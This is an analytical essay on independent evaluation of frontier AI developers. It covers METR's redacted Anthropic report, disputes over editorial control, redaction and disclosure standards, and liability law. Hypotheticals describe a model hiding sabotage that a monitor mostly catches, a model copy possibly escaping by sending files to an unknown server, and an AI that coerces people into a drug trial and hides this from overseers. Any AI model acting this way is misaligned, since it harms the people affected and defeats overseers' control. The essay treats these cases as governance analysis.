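METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. This makes the redactions a more serious limitation, because another expert might have read the same evidence differently. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

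Readers also have to trust Anthropic, since it supplied the data. A company could want investors to believe it is improving quickly if it is preparing for a stock market listing, or want the public to believe it is improving more slowly if it has a safety threshold at two. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic gave METR false figures, and METR could compare records with interviews. But METR did not independently test the unreleased models whose scores it used.

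The October terms might lead to a more open report, because they limit redactions to a set of narrow categories, whereas anything non-public could be redacted before. How much more open depends on those categories. Clubic reports that Anthropic considers details about training and computing power trade secrets, and METR would need to publish those details to explain the acceleration.

### Can six people cover Anthropic?

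Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience. A team with employee-level access receives as many documents as an employee does, and six people who have to read internal risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own evaluations will leave some of them unread. Krell still preferred the arrangement to having no evaluators, and said the real test was whether Anthropic would add more as its models became more capable.

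His objection is strongest against any claim that METR has checked the company as a whole. The acceleration assessment covered a few related questions and took 11 weeks, even with substantial help from two of the best-informed people at Anthropic. The October remit covers risks, incidents and safety practices across the company. Six evaluators can still find a serious problem if they choose well where to look, but if they don't mention an area, they may simply not have examined it.

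The acceleration report left much of Anthropic unexamined. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it couldn't check how they behave or whether they are as good at messy work as their test scores suggest. According to The Indian Express, the assessment was also separate from METR's work on the year's AI hacking incidents. The report addresses how fast Anthropic's models are improving but does not establish whether the company's safeguards can contain them.

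## What evaluators publish and what companies may withhold

METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had redacted its acceleration report. An evaluator with less bargaining power might not be allowed to disclose redactions. Evaluators have tried to make better terms standard through an open letter and a written code, while lawmakers have mostly regulated what developers publish about themselves.

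### The five conditions in the September letter

The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September want every frontier company to embed evaluators on at least these conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company, keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
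3. Evaluators publish their methods and findings, the access they had and the terms of the work. They can also speak to the company's board without going through its managers.
4. The company can't retaliate over an unflattering finding, for example with a lawsuit.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

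The letter would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety, and only for a limited time. The time limit is a good idea because many secrets become less sensitive over time. A description of a software flaw, for example, is mostly harmless once the company has fixed the flaw. But the letter doesn't specify how long the limit is or who decides whether a passage fits one of the five categories. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report because the evidence could speed up other AI developers, and a company could easily classify such evidence as intellectual property or public safety information. The letter's terms might therefore have made those redactions temporary without preventing them.

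More than 200 people had signed by mid-October, according to Reuters. Some run evaluation organisations that would get more work and more freedom if companies agreed. Others, such as the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, are professors with less to gain. The signatories also warned companies not to treat embedded evaluation as a replacement for wider access for independent researchers.

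### AEF-1 and METR's October statement

AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard, covers access and transparency as well as independence. METR staff helped write it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). An evaluator can publish the completed AEF-1 checklist with its report to show readers how it did the work.

A checklist works best for events, such as a payment or a refused request, but badly for pressure that never produces an event. Bak-Coleman objected that AEF-1 can't deal with the use of future access to influence current evaluations. An evaluator can truthfully report that the company granted every request and didn't change the text, even if the evaluator softened it in the hope of being given access again.

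In May 2026, METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, that it had tried not to invite salient comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. A list of redactions wouldn't reveal a comparison that METR decided not to write. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently at any time, and that it had set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. METR stood by its conclusions, but it wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what a company should disclose to the assessor and to the public.

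On 14 October, METR published a statement of its approach to risk assessment. CNA reports that METR proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about both redactions and limits on access. Three weeks later, METR linked to this statement when it explained its right to disclose Anthropic's redactions.

The letter would limit what a company can remove. In November, METR accepted almost unlimited removal but told readers about it. It also said that its report describes every redaction important to its conclusions, in a table or at the relevant point in the text, and it gave the same assurance in its shorter review of Anthropic's August risk report. If readers find no such note and trust METR's judgement of what is important, they can assume that nothing important is missing. The assurance doesn't help them check a conclusion whose evidence has been removed.

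### The October dispute over editorial control

In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication despite their September promises. Its two sources, unnamed people familiar with the talks, said both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

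The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the talks had covered having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring embedded evaluators from working at another company at the same time.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description wasn't accurate for all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. A right to approve reports is editorial control, so the reply confirms part of the story. This arrangement also restricts evaluators most when they are new and have the most reason to please the company.

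OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. However, a contract seen by Reuters, of a kind AI companies already use with some evaluators, can bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

The power such a clause gives the company depends on how it defines "confidential". If the word covers everything that isn't public, the company can withhold nearly every fact in the report, because an embedded evaluator is there to learn what the public doesn't know. Suppose an evaluator writes that Larkspur's monitoring software missed 52 of 200 acts of sabotage. Larkspur could remove both numbers, leave a sentence saying that the software "performed less well than claimed", and truthfully say that it hadn't changed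 the conclusion. A promise of editorial independence therefore means little unless the agreement defines confidential information narrowly.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material and share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public.

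Companies have a strong legal reason to guard trade secrets, which, unlike patented inventions, lose their protection once they become public. In the United States, the owner must also take reasonable steps to keep the information secret. A company can later reverse a mistaken redaction but not a mistaken disclosure. Evaluators also take confidentiality seriously. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

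Protecting a company's secrets conflicts most with publishing evidence when the secret is the cause of the risk. If Larkspur has found a training method that makes Heron much better at hacking, the method explains the danger and is also what competitors most want to know. Evaluators can sometimes publish a ratio or a range instead. For example, they could write that Heron's hacking score doubled while its training budget rose by less than a fifth. Readers would then know that something other than money caused the improvement, without learning what it was.

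Misuse creates a different conflict, because the best proof that a safeguard fails is a working attack on it. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker about 90 days to fix them before publishing the details. That works for many AI safeguards, but some information stays dangerous, such as a transcript in which Heron gives good instructions for making a dangerous virus, even after Larkspur fixes the filter. The evaluator can publish the number of successful attempts and how experts judged the answers, but show the transcripts only to people with the right security clearance.

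Evaluators also have test questions to keep secret. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a safety benchmark with reserve questions that it can rotate in, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The same source describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which Google couldn't see the evaluator's questions. The organisations involved published only the method, not the model's score. This may be reasonable for a trial of the technique, but the score would have been more useful to someone deciding whether to trust Gemini.

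Customer data is usually easier to handle, because evaluators can report how often a problem occurred and seldom need to print what a customer typed. Rare incidents are harder. If Heron disrupted a hospital, even a report without names could identify the hospital, so the customer should have a say in what is published, as well as the company.

A company about to sell shares to the public has another reason for caution. American securities law limits how it may promote itself around the sale, and its prospectus must not mislead investors by leaving out important facts. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled could look like promotion, while a failed safety evaluation could lower the share price. Lawyers may want to delay publishing either result until they have checked it against the prospectus.

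This is a good reason to agree on a publication date, but not to suppress a finding. The company may well have to tell investors about a failure important enough to affect its share price. Editing the report also adds to the company's legal risk, because American regulators can treat an outsider's statement as the company's own if the company helped prepare it or endorsed it.

Losing evidence to redactions does more damage in AI than it would in an established field, even when each redaction has a good reason. Investors can rely on a one-page opinion from an accountant because thousands of accountants apply the same rules to the same kind of records. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that the study of losing control of AI has no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised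 claims that anyone can cleanly verify. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, warned that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on "opaque judgment". Researchers improve a method by seeing where it went wrong, which they can't do with a verdict alone.

### What the law requires

METR's *Notes* includes a guide, meant for AI companies' staff, to the main rules on frontier developers: California's SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The table compares the rules in California, New York and the EU.

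| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess risks | Developers with over $500m in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same developers as in California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who does the assessing | The developer, which must disclose how far it used outsiders | The developer | The provider; the Code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions. The EU's AI Office can also test models or appoint experts |
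| What the regulator gets | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Serious incidents within 72 hours; a registration statement | Under the Code, a report on each model, normally before release; first reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | The developer's safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | The developer's safety framework and reports on its models | Under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
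| When it applies | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; the Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

None of these three regimes entitles the public to read an outside evaluator's full report. A California developer that used no outside evaluators would comply by saying so. In Europe, signatories of the Code send the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The Code also provides for those evaluators to keep control over publishing their own findings, which some evaluators' contracts have not allowed.

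Californians also can't use the state's public records law to obtain the summaries of risks from internal use. The public therefore learns least about models that a company hasn't released. Outside evaluators could fill this gap if their contracts let them publish findings about those models, but Transluce's agreement with OpenAI doesn't allow this.

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can compare the versions later. METR stated in November how redactions affected its conclusions, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to do this. The rule covers the developer's own documents but not an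 evaluator's report.

Illinois's SB 315 also calls for third-party audits, which would be much more useful to the public if people could read the auditor's own words. The public version of Anthropic's August report made the company's acceleration seem lower than the private version did, and a company's summary of an audit could mislead readers in the same way.

The version of California's AB 1405 that the state Assembly passed in 2025 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before they carry out the audits it covers, and would give the public a way to report misconduct. Enrolment would start in 2027. The bill would make it harder for an unqualified firm to sell favourable verdicts, but it wouldn't require any developer to hire an auditor or publish the result.

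### A model disclosure

These rules and practices can be combined into one standard form. Suppose an invented evaluator called Northgate spends six weeks testing the software that monitors Heron. Larkspur claims that this monitor catches at least 90% of attempts at sabotage, and both sides agree on 2 March to use 90% as the pass mark. The monitor fails, and Northgate publishes this disclosure:

| Field | Northgate's entry |
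|---|---|
| Finding | The monitor failed. It caught 148 of 200 sabotage attempts (74%), and the pass mark was 90%. |
| Scope | The monitor as it stood on 1 March, on Heron's coding work inside Larkspur. Northgate did not examine customers' use of Heron, or whether Heron would attempt sabotage without instructions. |
| Access refused | Larkspur says its engineers also review samples of Heron's code. It refused to show Northgate the review records, so Northgate can't say whether they catch what the monitor misses. |
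| Methods | Northgate told Heron to hide a flaw in its code in each of 200 tasks based on Larkspur's real work. An attempt counted as caught if the monitor raised an alarm within an hour. |
| Confidence | The 95% interval is about 67% to 80%. Northgate has high confidence that the monitor would miss the 90% mark on attempts like these, and low confidence about attempts that Heron might devise on its own. |
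| Dissent | One of the five evaluators considers 40 of the tasks unrealistic. Without them, the monitor caught 128 of 160 attempts (80%) and still failed. Larkspur accepts the count but says that engineers' reviews raise the overall rate above 90%. |
| Funding and interests | An industry pool paid a fixed fee. Larkspur provided free use of Heron worth $180,000. One evaluator left Larkspur 14 months ago. Nobody on the team has discussed a job there. |
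| Deadlines | Testing ended on 17 April. Larkspur received the draft on 1 May and had until 15 May to request redactions. A referee whom both sides had accepted beforehand settled disputes by 22 May. Northgate published on 29 May. |

A log of redactions accompanies it:

| Category | What Larkspur removed | Effect on the report | When the redaction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | How the 52 missed attempts evaded the monitor | The verdict stands, but readers can't judge how hard the flaw is to fix | When Larkspur fixes the flaw, or on 27 August at the latest |
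| Intellectual property | The monitor's design and running costs | The verdict stands, but readers can't check Northgate's view that Larkspur chose too cheap a monitor. Northgate disputes this redaction | The referee reviews it after a year |
| Individual privacy | The names of three engineers | None | Never |

Larkspur also asked Northgate to remove the 74% figure, because competitors would quote it in their advertising. The referee refused, since embarrassment isn't one of the permitted categories.

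The log separates two conclusions that deserve different amounts of trust. Readers can check the verdict against the published numbers, though they have to trust Northgate's count, but they can't check its explanation for the failure because the evidence is in the second redaction. A general note that Larkspur had "removed some confidential information" would have left them unsure about both. If the referee had let Larkspur remove the numbers, the log would have needed to include a statement that the verdict also depended on Northgate's word.

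The entry on refused access matters just as much. Larkspur's main defence is that engineers catch what the monitor misses, but it withheld the review records that could prove this. Readers can draw their own conclusion because Northgate reported the refusal. If Northgate had listed only what it examined, few would have noticed that the records were missing.

Several details follow guidance from ISED, Canada's industry department. *What information should AI evaluators share?* says evaluators should explain what they are measuring and why their method suits it, and must give enough context for readers to judge how far a result applies elsewhere. Northgate therefore states that Heron acted on instructions. A monitor might do better or worse against sabotage that Heron planned by itself, and the test can't show which.

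The UK AI Security Institute (2026) belongs to a network of government institutes, from nine countries and the EU, that works on evaluation methods. Guidance on the institute's website recommends that evaluators use report templates and explicitly state their justifications and uncertainties when they draw conclusions about the real world. A shared template would make it easier to compare Larkspur with its competitors, which METR avoided doing in May.

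The entry on interests covers more than the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment. It includes a recent job and would include job talks, two of the gaps Bak-Coleman found. It also counts free use of the model as something of value.

Without deadlines, Larkspur could keep the failure secret by answering slowly. Here it has two weeks to respond, and Northgate publishes on 29 May whether or not it does. If Larkspur planned to release Heron on 20 May, these dates would have to be earlier, because customers need the finding before they start to rely on the model. But two weeks may be too short to find every dangerous detail in a long technical report, so the referee should be able to grant a short extension for a named passage while the rest of the report comes out on time.

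### Urgent private notice

Some findings are too urgent to wait for a referee. Suppose that on 10 April, midway through the test, a Northgate evaluator notices that a copy of Heron has been sending files to an unknown server for a week. The transfers might be an escape attempt, the work of an intruder, or an undocumented backup. Publishing at once could warn an intruder, or cause needless alarm if the transfers are only a backup, but waiting until 29 May could be disastrous.

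Northgate should tell Larkspur's security team within the hour and write to the board the same day. This notice can be short and tentative, because its purpose is to get someone to look. It should include details that a public report would leave out, such as the server's address. Publication needs a higher standard of proof, because a false accusation is hard to take back once newspapers have reported it.

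The board needs its own copy because managers with a release date may be tempted to play down the problem. The September letter calls for "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards in such cases. Under the White House Accord, a committee of independent board members already receives the results of outside reviews. If Larkspur is preparing to sell shares, its directors have a personal reason to pay attention, because American directors sign the document that registers the shares and investors can sue them if it leaves out something important.

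Reporting to the regulator is harder. The incident-reporting deadlines in California and New York apply to the developer, so Northgate would normally have to rely on Larkspur to report. California's SB 53 protects a developer's employees who raise concerns about serious risks, if assessing or managing those risks is part of their job. An embedded evaluator is Northgate's employee, so that protection probably doesn't cover her. The law also provides for a channel through which the public can report serious incidents to the state. She could use it, but Larkspur might then sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

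The contract should therefore let evaluators warn a regulator directly, with the full evidence, when they reasonably believe that serious harm is close. It could require them to tell the company first unless that would increase the danger. A false alarm would take up some staff time at Larkspur and lead to an awkward phone call with the state, which are minor problems compared with a missed escape.

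A private warning also shouldn't be used to keep the problem from the public, though Larkspur might argue that telling the board and the state is enough. In its May disclosure, Northgate should still report that it sent an urgent notice on 10 April, what kind of problem the notice concerned, and how long Larkspur took to act, even if the server's address stays secret permanently.

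## How a failed evaluation could make a developer liable

Plaintiffs can also use a published finding in court. Suppose Northgate tests Heron's safeguards against hacking and finds that skilled users can get round them in an afternoon. Heron fails a criterion that Northgate and Larkspur agreed on beforehand, and Larkspur releases it anyway. Five months later, a criminal uses Heron to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues Larkspur. It can use Northgate's report under ordinary American law, even if no statute mentions evaluations.

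### What the report would prove

The report is most useful as proof that Larkspur knew about the danger. Negligence covers only risks that a reasonable company would have foreseen, and Larkspur can hardly call this one unforeseeable after reading about it. The hearsay rule generally stops a party from using an out-of-court statement to prove that the statement is true, but the hospital can offer the report just to show what Larkspur had read. To prove that the safeguards were weak, the hospital would probably need someone from Northgate to testify, and the judge would first have to accept Northgate's methods as reliable.

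The hospital must also show that Larkspur took too little care. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented, and a good evaluation can provide evidence of both. But Larkspur could answer that the criterion was far stricter than industry practice, or that the company added other protections after the test. If Larkspur had broken its own safety policy, the hospital would want to tell the jury that too. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) challenges the assumption that voluntary commitments are unenforceable.

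Safety testing has already become an issue in lawsuits over chatbots. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the case of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. The complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI answered that the model, GPT-4o, had passed thorough testing, including on users' mental health, and pointed to its published scorecard. OpenAI would probably have been unable to use this defense if the model had failed those tests.

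A victim can also claim that a product's design is defective. In many states, the test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have made the product safer at an acceptable cost. If Northgate found that a second filter stops most of the attacks the first one misses, it has described such an alternative. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, considers this test very close to negligence.

Courts have not settled whether AI models count as products. In 2025, a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as one at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies. Even if models are products, product liability law covers only those that a company sells or distributes. OpenAI was still testing the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face and had not released it, so a claim over that attack would probably have to rely on negligence.

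Knowledge of a danger can also lead to punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. Courts reserve these for outrageous conduct, such as consciously disregarding a serious risk. Releasing Heron unchanged a week after it failed could look like conscious disregard. If Larkspur had strengthened the safeguards and tested them again, the same report would help show that it was careful.

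A hospital that lost only money may also be unable to recover it, because American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial loss in negligence cases. Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow such claims where a model behaves much as a human criminal would.

### Why causation remains hard

The hospital has to show that the attack would not have happened without Heron. If the criminal used Heron through Larkspur's servers, the hospital may be able to prove this from the logs. If Larkspur had published the weights, the criminal could have run a private copy, and Larkspur would have no logs of its use. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to prefer publishing the weights, which is the riskier kind of release.

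The hospital also has to show that what Larkspur did wrong caused the harm. Even if Larkspur was careless to skip a second round of tests, it can argue that those tests would not have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan reports that the law professor Gabriel Weil thinks many claims will fail this requirement because nobody can trace how such an opaque system came to misbehave.

A deserving claim could fail because victims must usually show that a fix would more likely than not have prevented the disaster. Suppose Heron has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a fix would cut this to 0.5%. If an unfixed Heron causes the disaster, there is a 75% chance that the fix would have prevented it, which meets the standard. If the fix would cut the risk only to 1.2%, that chance falls to 40%, and the victims could lose. Yet if the disaster would cost $20bn, even this weaker fix prevents $160m of harm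 on average, so a careful company should pay $150m for it.

Ramakrishnan replies that American courts often relax the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. If a company failed to give a warning, for example, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded it. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz* (1998), holding that a jury may infer that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely.

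This reasoning would help the hospital because Northgate's finding was about the same danger that later materialised. A finding that Heron gives poor medical advice would not help. Victims therefore benefit when evaluators say exactly which danger a criterion covers.

Plaintiffs also need experts to explain the evidence. Ramakrishnan warns that many of the best-qualified people used to work for the developers or depend on them for access, so they may not want to testify. A published report at least records some of what these experts know before they have to take a side in a lawsuit.

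### When a $150m fix pays for itself

Suppose the disaster would do $20bn of harm and has a 2% chance of happening, so the expected harm is $400m. The fix costs $150m and cuts the chance to 0.5% and the expected harm to $100m. Larkspur ought to make the fix because it prevents $300m of expected harm for $150m.

Larkspur, however, pays only if victims sue and win. If they win 30% of the time, its expected damages are $120m without the fix and $30m with it. The $90m saved is less than the fix costs, so a company that cared only about money would skip it.

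Suppose a failed evaluation raises the victims' chance of winning damages to 80% if Larkspur has left the model unfixed, but the chance stays at 30% if it has fixed the model. Expected damages without the fix rise to $320m. The fix now saves Larkspur $290m, so it is worth making.

The result changes again if Larkspur can pay only $5bn before it goes bankrupt. Its expected damages are then $80m without the fix and $7.5m with it. The $72.5m saving is less than the fix costs, so Larkspur skips it even though the victims would probably win. Under this rule, Larkspur would have to be able to pay about $10.3bn in damages before the fix was worth its cost.

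### From evidence to compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could attach increasingly strong consequences to a failed evaluation. The table applies five rules to the same disaster and the same $150m fix. All the percentages are invented.

| Rule | Victims' chance of winning | What the fix saves Larkspur | What it saves if Larkspur can pay only $5bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure is only evidence | 30%, fixed or not | $90m | $22.5m |
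| Failure creates a presumption of negligence | 80% without the fix, 30% with it | $290m | $72.5m |
| A pass earns a safe harbour, which a failure loses | 30% without the fix, none with it | $120m | $30m |
| Strict liability | 80%, fixed or not | $240m | $60m |
| Presumption, plus insurance for the full $20bn | 80% without the fix, 30% with it | $290m in premiums | $290m in premiums |

Treating a failed evaluation only as evidence requires no new law, and a jury can ignore a badly designed test. But the outcome depends heavily on the lawyers, the experts and the jury.

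A rebuttable presumption is fair because Larkspur holds the records that would show whether it was careful. Ramakrishnan supports a similar approach when a model malfunctions badly, such as by encouraging a user to commit suicide. He would let a jury find the developer negligent from that behaviour alone, and suggests that a judge could even shift the burden of proof to the developer. A failed evaluation is weaker evidence than an actual malfunction, so a legislature should limit the presumption to serious failures and to the kind of harm the test examined.

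The safe harbour alone doesn't save Larkspur enough to pay for the fix, because failing the evaluation only returns the company to the ordinary 30%. Adding the presumption would raise the saving to $320m. Either way, victims would get nothing if a model passed and still caused a disaster.

Under strict liability, a failed evaluation would matter mainly for punitive damages, unless lawmakers made it the trigger for liability. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) contains a model bill that would make a frontier developer strictly liable if its AI model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, did $1bn of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The developer could not defend itself by saying that the AI model acted on its own.

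Weil prefers strict liability because it gives developers a reason to invent new precautions. If the $150m fix is a new technique that no rival uses, a jury may decide that a reasonable developer could do without it. Larkspur would then avoid liability for negligence, but not strict liability.

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would discourage useful services whose benefits go mostly to other people. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe medicine doses might train its model not to provide any dosing information. He also thinks strict liability gives a company on the edge of bankruptcy less reason to be careful, because taking precautions is no defence in court. The last column of the table shows this effect, though neither the $60m nor the $72.5m would cover the cost of the fix.

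Only insurance solves the problem of the company that can't pay. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposed requiring developers to buy liability cover that increases with the dangerous abilities of their models, unless they can show enough capital to pay for the harm themselves. An insurer that saw Northgate's report would charge Larkspur more until it made the fix. The saving in the table assumes that the insurer prices the risk accurately and that someone will sell $20bn of cover for a kind of disaster that has never happened, and both assumptions are doubtful.

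### Comparing liability with a ban

A ban on releasing Heron until it passes would make Larkspur fix the model before release, even if victims were unlikely to win in court or Larkspur had too little money to pay them. But a ban also makes a wrong test result more expensive. Suppose Northgate's test was wrong and the true chance of disaster is only 0.02%, so the expected harm is $4m. Under the presumption, Larkspur's expected damages are $3.2m, and a company confident in its own evidence would release the model. Under a ban, Larkspur must spend $150m on the fix to prevent less than $4m of harm. Tests of frontier models are unreliable enough for such errors to happen often.

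Another reason to prefer liability to a ban is that evaluators may mistakenly pass a dangerous model. A ban on models that fail would not stop its release, but victims could still sue under every rule in the table except the safe harbour. Strict liability would give them the best chance of winning, because it does not depend on what an evaluator found.

The economist Steven Shavell provided a way to compare the two approaches long before anyone had to regulate AI. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations:

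- **Knowledge.** Liability works well when the company understands its risks better than the regulator does. Larkspur knows Heron better than any official, but an independent evaluator may be more willing to recognise a problem.
- **Ability to pay.** Regulation is better when the harm could exceed what the company owns. For frontier AI this is probably the strongest argument for a ban.
- **Escaping suit.** Regulation is also better when victims are unlikely to sue, for example because they can't tell which model harmed them.
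- **Administrative cost.** Courts deal only with the cases that people bring, while a regulator has to check every covered model, including the harmless ones. With so few frontier models, this advantage of liability is small.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best for society, because regulators lack perfect information and liability is too weak when victims don't sue or companies can't pay. In Larkspur's case, a presumption of negligence would be enough for harm that the company could pay for. A ban makes more sense where a failed test points to a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company.

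Compulsory insurance comes closest to a ban, because Larkspur can't release Heron if no insurer will cover it and Larkspur can't self-insure. Weil acknowledged that compulsory insurance is partly regulation. The main difference from regulation by officials is that an insurer loses money if it is too lenient and loses a customer if it is too strict, while an official may worry more about a disaster than about a useful model that is never released.

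### Amodei's positions

Amodei supports both approaches. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a release. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test each model above a computing-power threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could act only on those four risks, with protections against political favouritism.

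In November, he added that new legislation should not weaken existing liability. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he wrote that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", with responsibility divided according to fault. He said that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, but he rejected the view that liability alone can ensure safety.

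Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei, reports that his November principles still let the government block the release of unacceptably risky models, and extend that power to their training and internal use.

Amodei therefore rejects the safe harbour but does not go as far as strict liability. His position is close to Shavell's conclusion, though it also suits Anthropic. A fault-based rule costs a company less than strict liability if it can show it was careful, and Anthropic has spent heavily on evidence of its care. Amodei did not say whether a failed evaluation should shift the burden of proof.

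### Companies might stop looking

The most serious objection to liability is that a company could protect itself by not testing. Suppose Larkspur suspects that Heron would fail. If it never invites an evaluator, victims still win 30% of the time and its expected damages are $120m. If Heron is tested and fails, and Larkspur fixes it, the fix costs $150m and expected damages are $30m. The total is $180m, which is $60m more than if Larkspur had not tested.

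Ramakrishnan considers this problem especially worrying in AI because society relies on developers to discover what their own models can do. Makers of toxic chemicals have had the same reason not to study their products.

Lawmakers could apply the presumption to any frontier developer that doesn't admit a qualified evaluator. Larkspur's expected damages without a test would then rise to $320m, making testing the much cheaper option. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that harm someone after failing to hire competent, independent evaluators. He doubts that any change to liability would remove the incentive entirely and concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate their risks.

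A company could also choose a lenient evaluator. If Northgate passed the unfixed Heron, Larkspur's expected damages would fall from $320m to $120m. A false pass would be worth $200m to Larkspur, a hundred times the $2m annual fee in the earlier example. Making evaluations matter in court greatly increases the pressure on evaluators, so lawmakers should first stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. They could also let juries hear about a pass without making it legal proof of care.

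Hiding the result is harder but possible. Larkspur could have its lawyers commission the test and claim the report is a confidential legal document. It could also settle with the hospital on condition that nobody discusses the case. Courts can order companies to hand over most relevant records and punish them for destroying evidence, but victims first have to know enough to sue. The publication terms evaluators negotiate therefore also matter to victims. Ramakrishnan would also let legislatures impose extra damages on developers that fail to disclose a harmful incident.

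*Catastrophic Liability* argues from cases in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. A record of finding and fixing problems is good evidence of care, but if a developer found a problem and did nothing, the same record would be strong evidence against it.

### Damages come too late

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes that when a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked such a disaster, the developer should pay for that risk.

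He gives the example of an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial and hides this from its overseers. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10m in total. A court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn. The expected cost of that risk is $2bn, so each participant would receive another $20m in punitive damages.

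That award is 200 times the compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness for such awards, a requirement Weil wants to change. The 0.2% figure would be hard to establish, although evaluations could provide some evidence for it. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risk before any accident has shown how the system fails.

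Weil admits that the approach also depends on smaller accidents happening before a larger one. A developer that expects no smaller accidents has little reason to fear the award. A failed evaluation is also a warning, and a regulator could act on it immediately, but nobody can sue over it until the model hurts someone.

Ramakrishnan points out that relying on damages is also dangerous because a developer that expects a ruinous judgment may take even bigger risks, since only a huge success could save it. One possible remedy is to make directors and senior managers personally liable if a catastrophe follows their failure to hire independent evaluators. Their personal wealth would not cover the harm either, but they would find it harder to treat bankruptcy as only the company's problem.

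### Small developers and new products

Liability might also deter small companies and slow useful inventions. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that American software flourished partly because it largely escaped liability. He notes that the government has shielded other technologies too, including Covid vaccines and SpaceX's rocket launches. He compares AI, in Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II*, to a spring whose water gives people intelligence, and asks whether the seller should be held responsible for everything customers do with the water.

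That is a strong argument against making developers pay for every misuse. It is weaker against a rule that applies only after a serious failed evaluation, because by then the developer knows what is wrong with the model.

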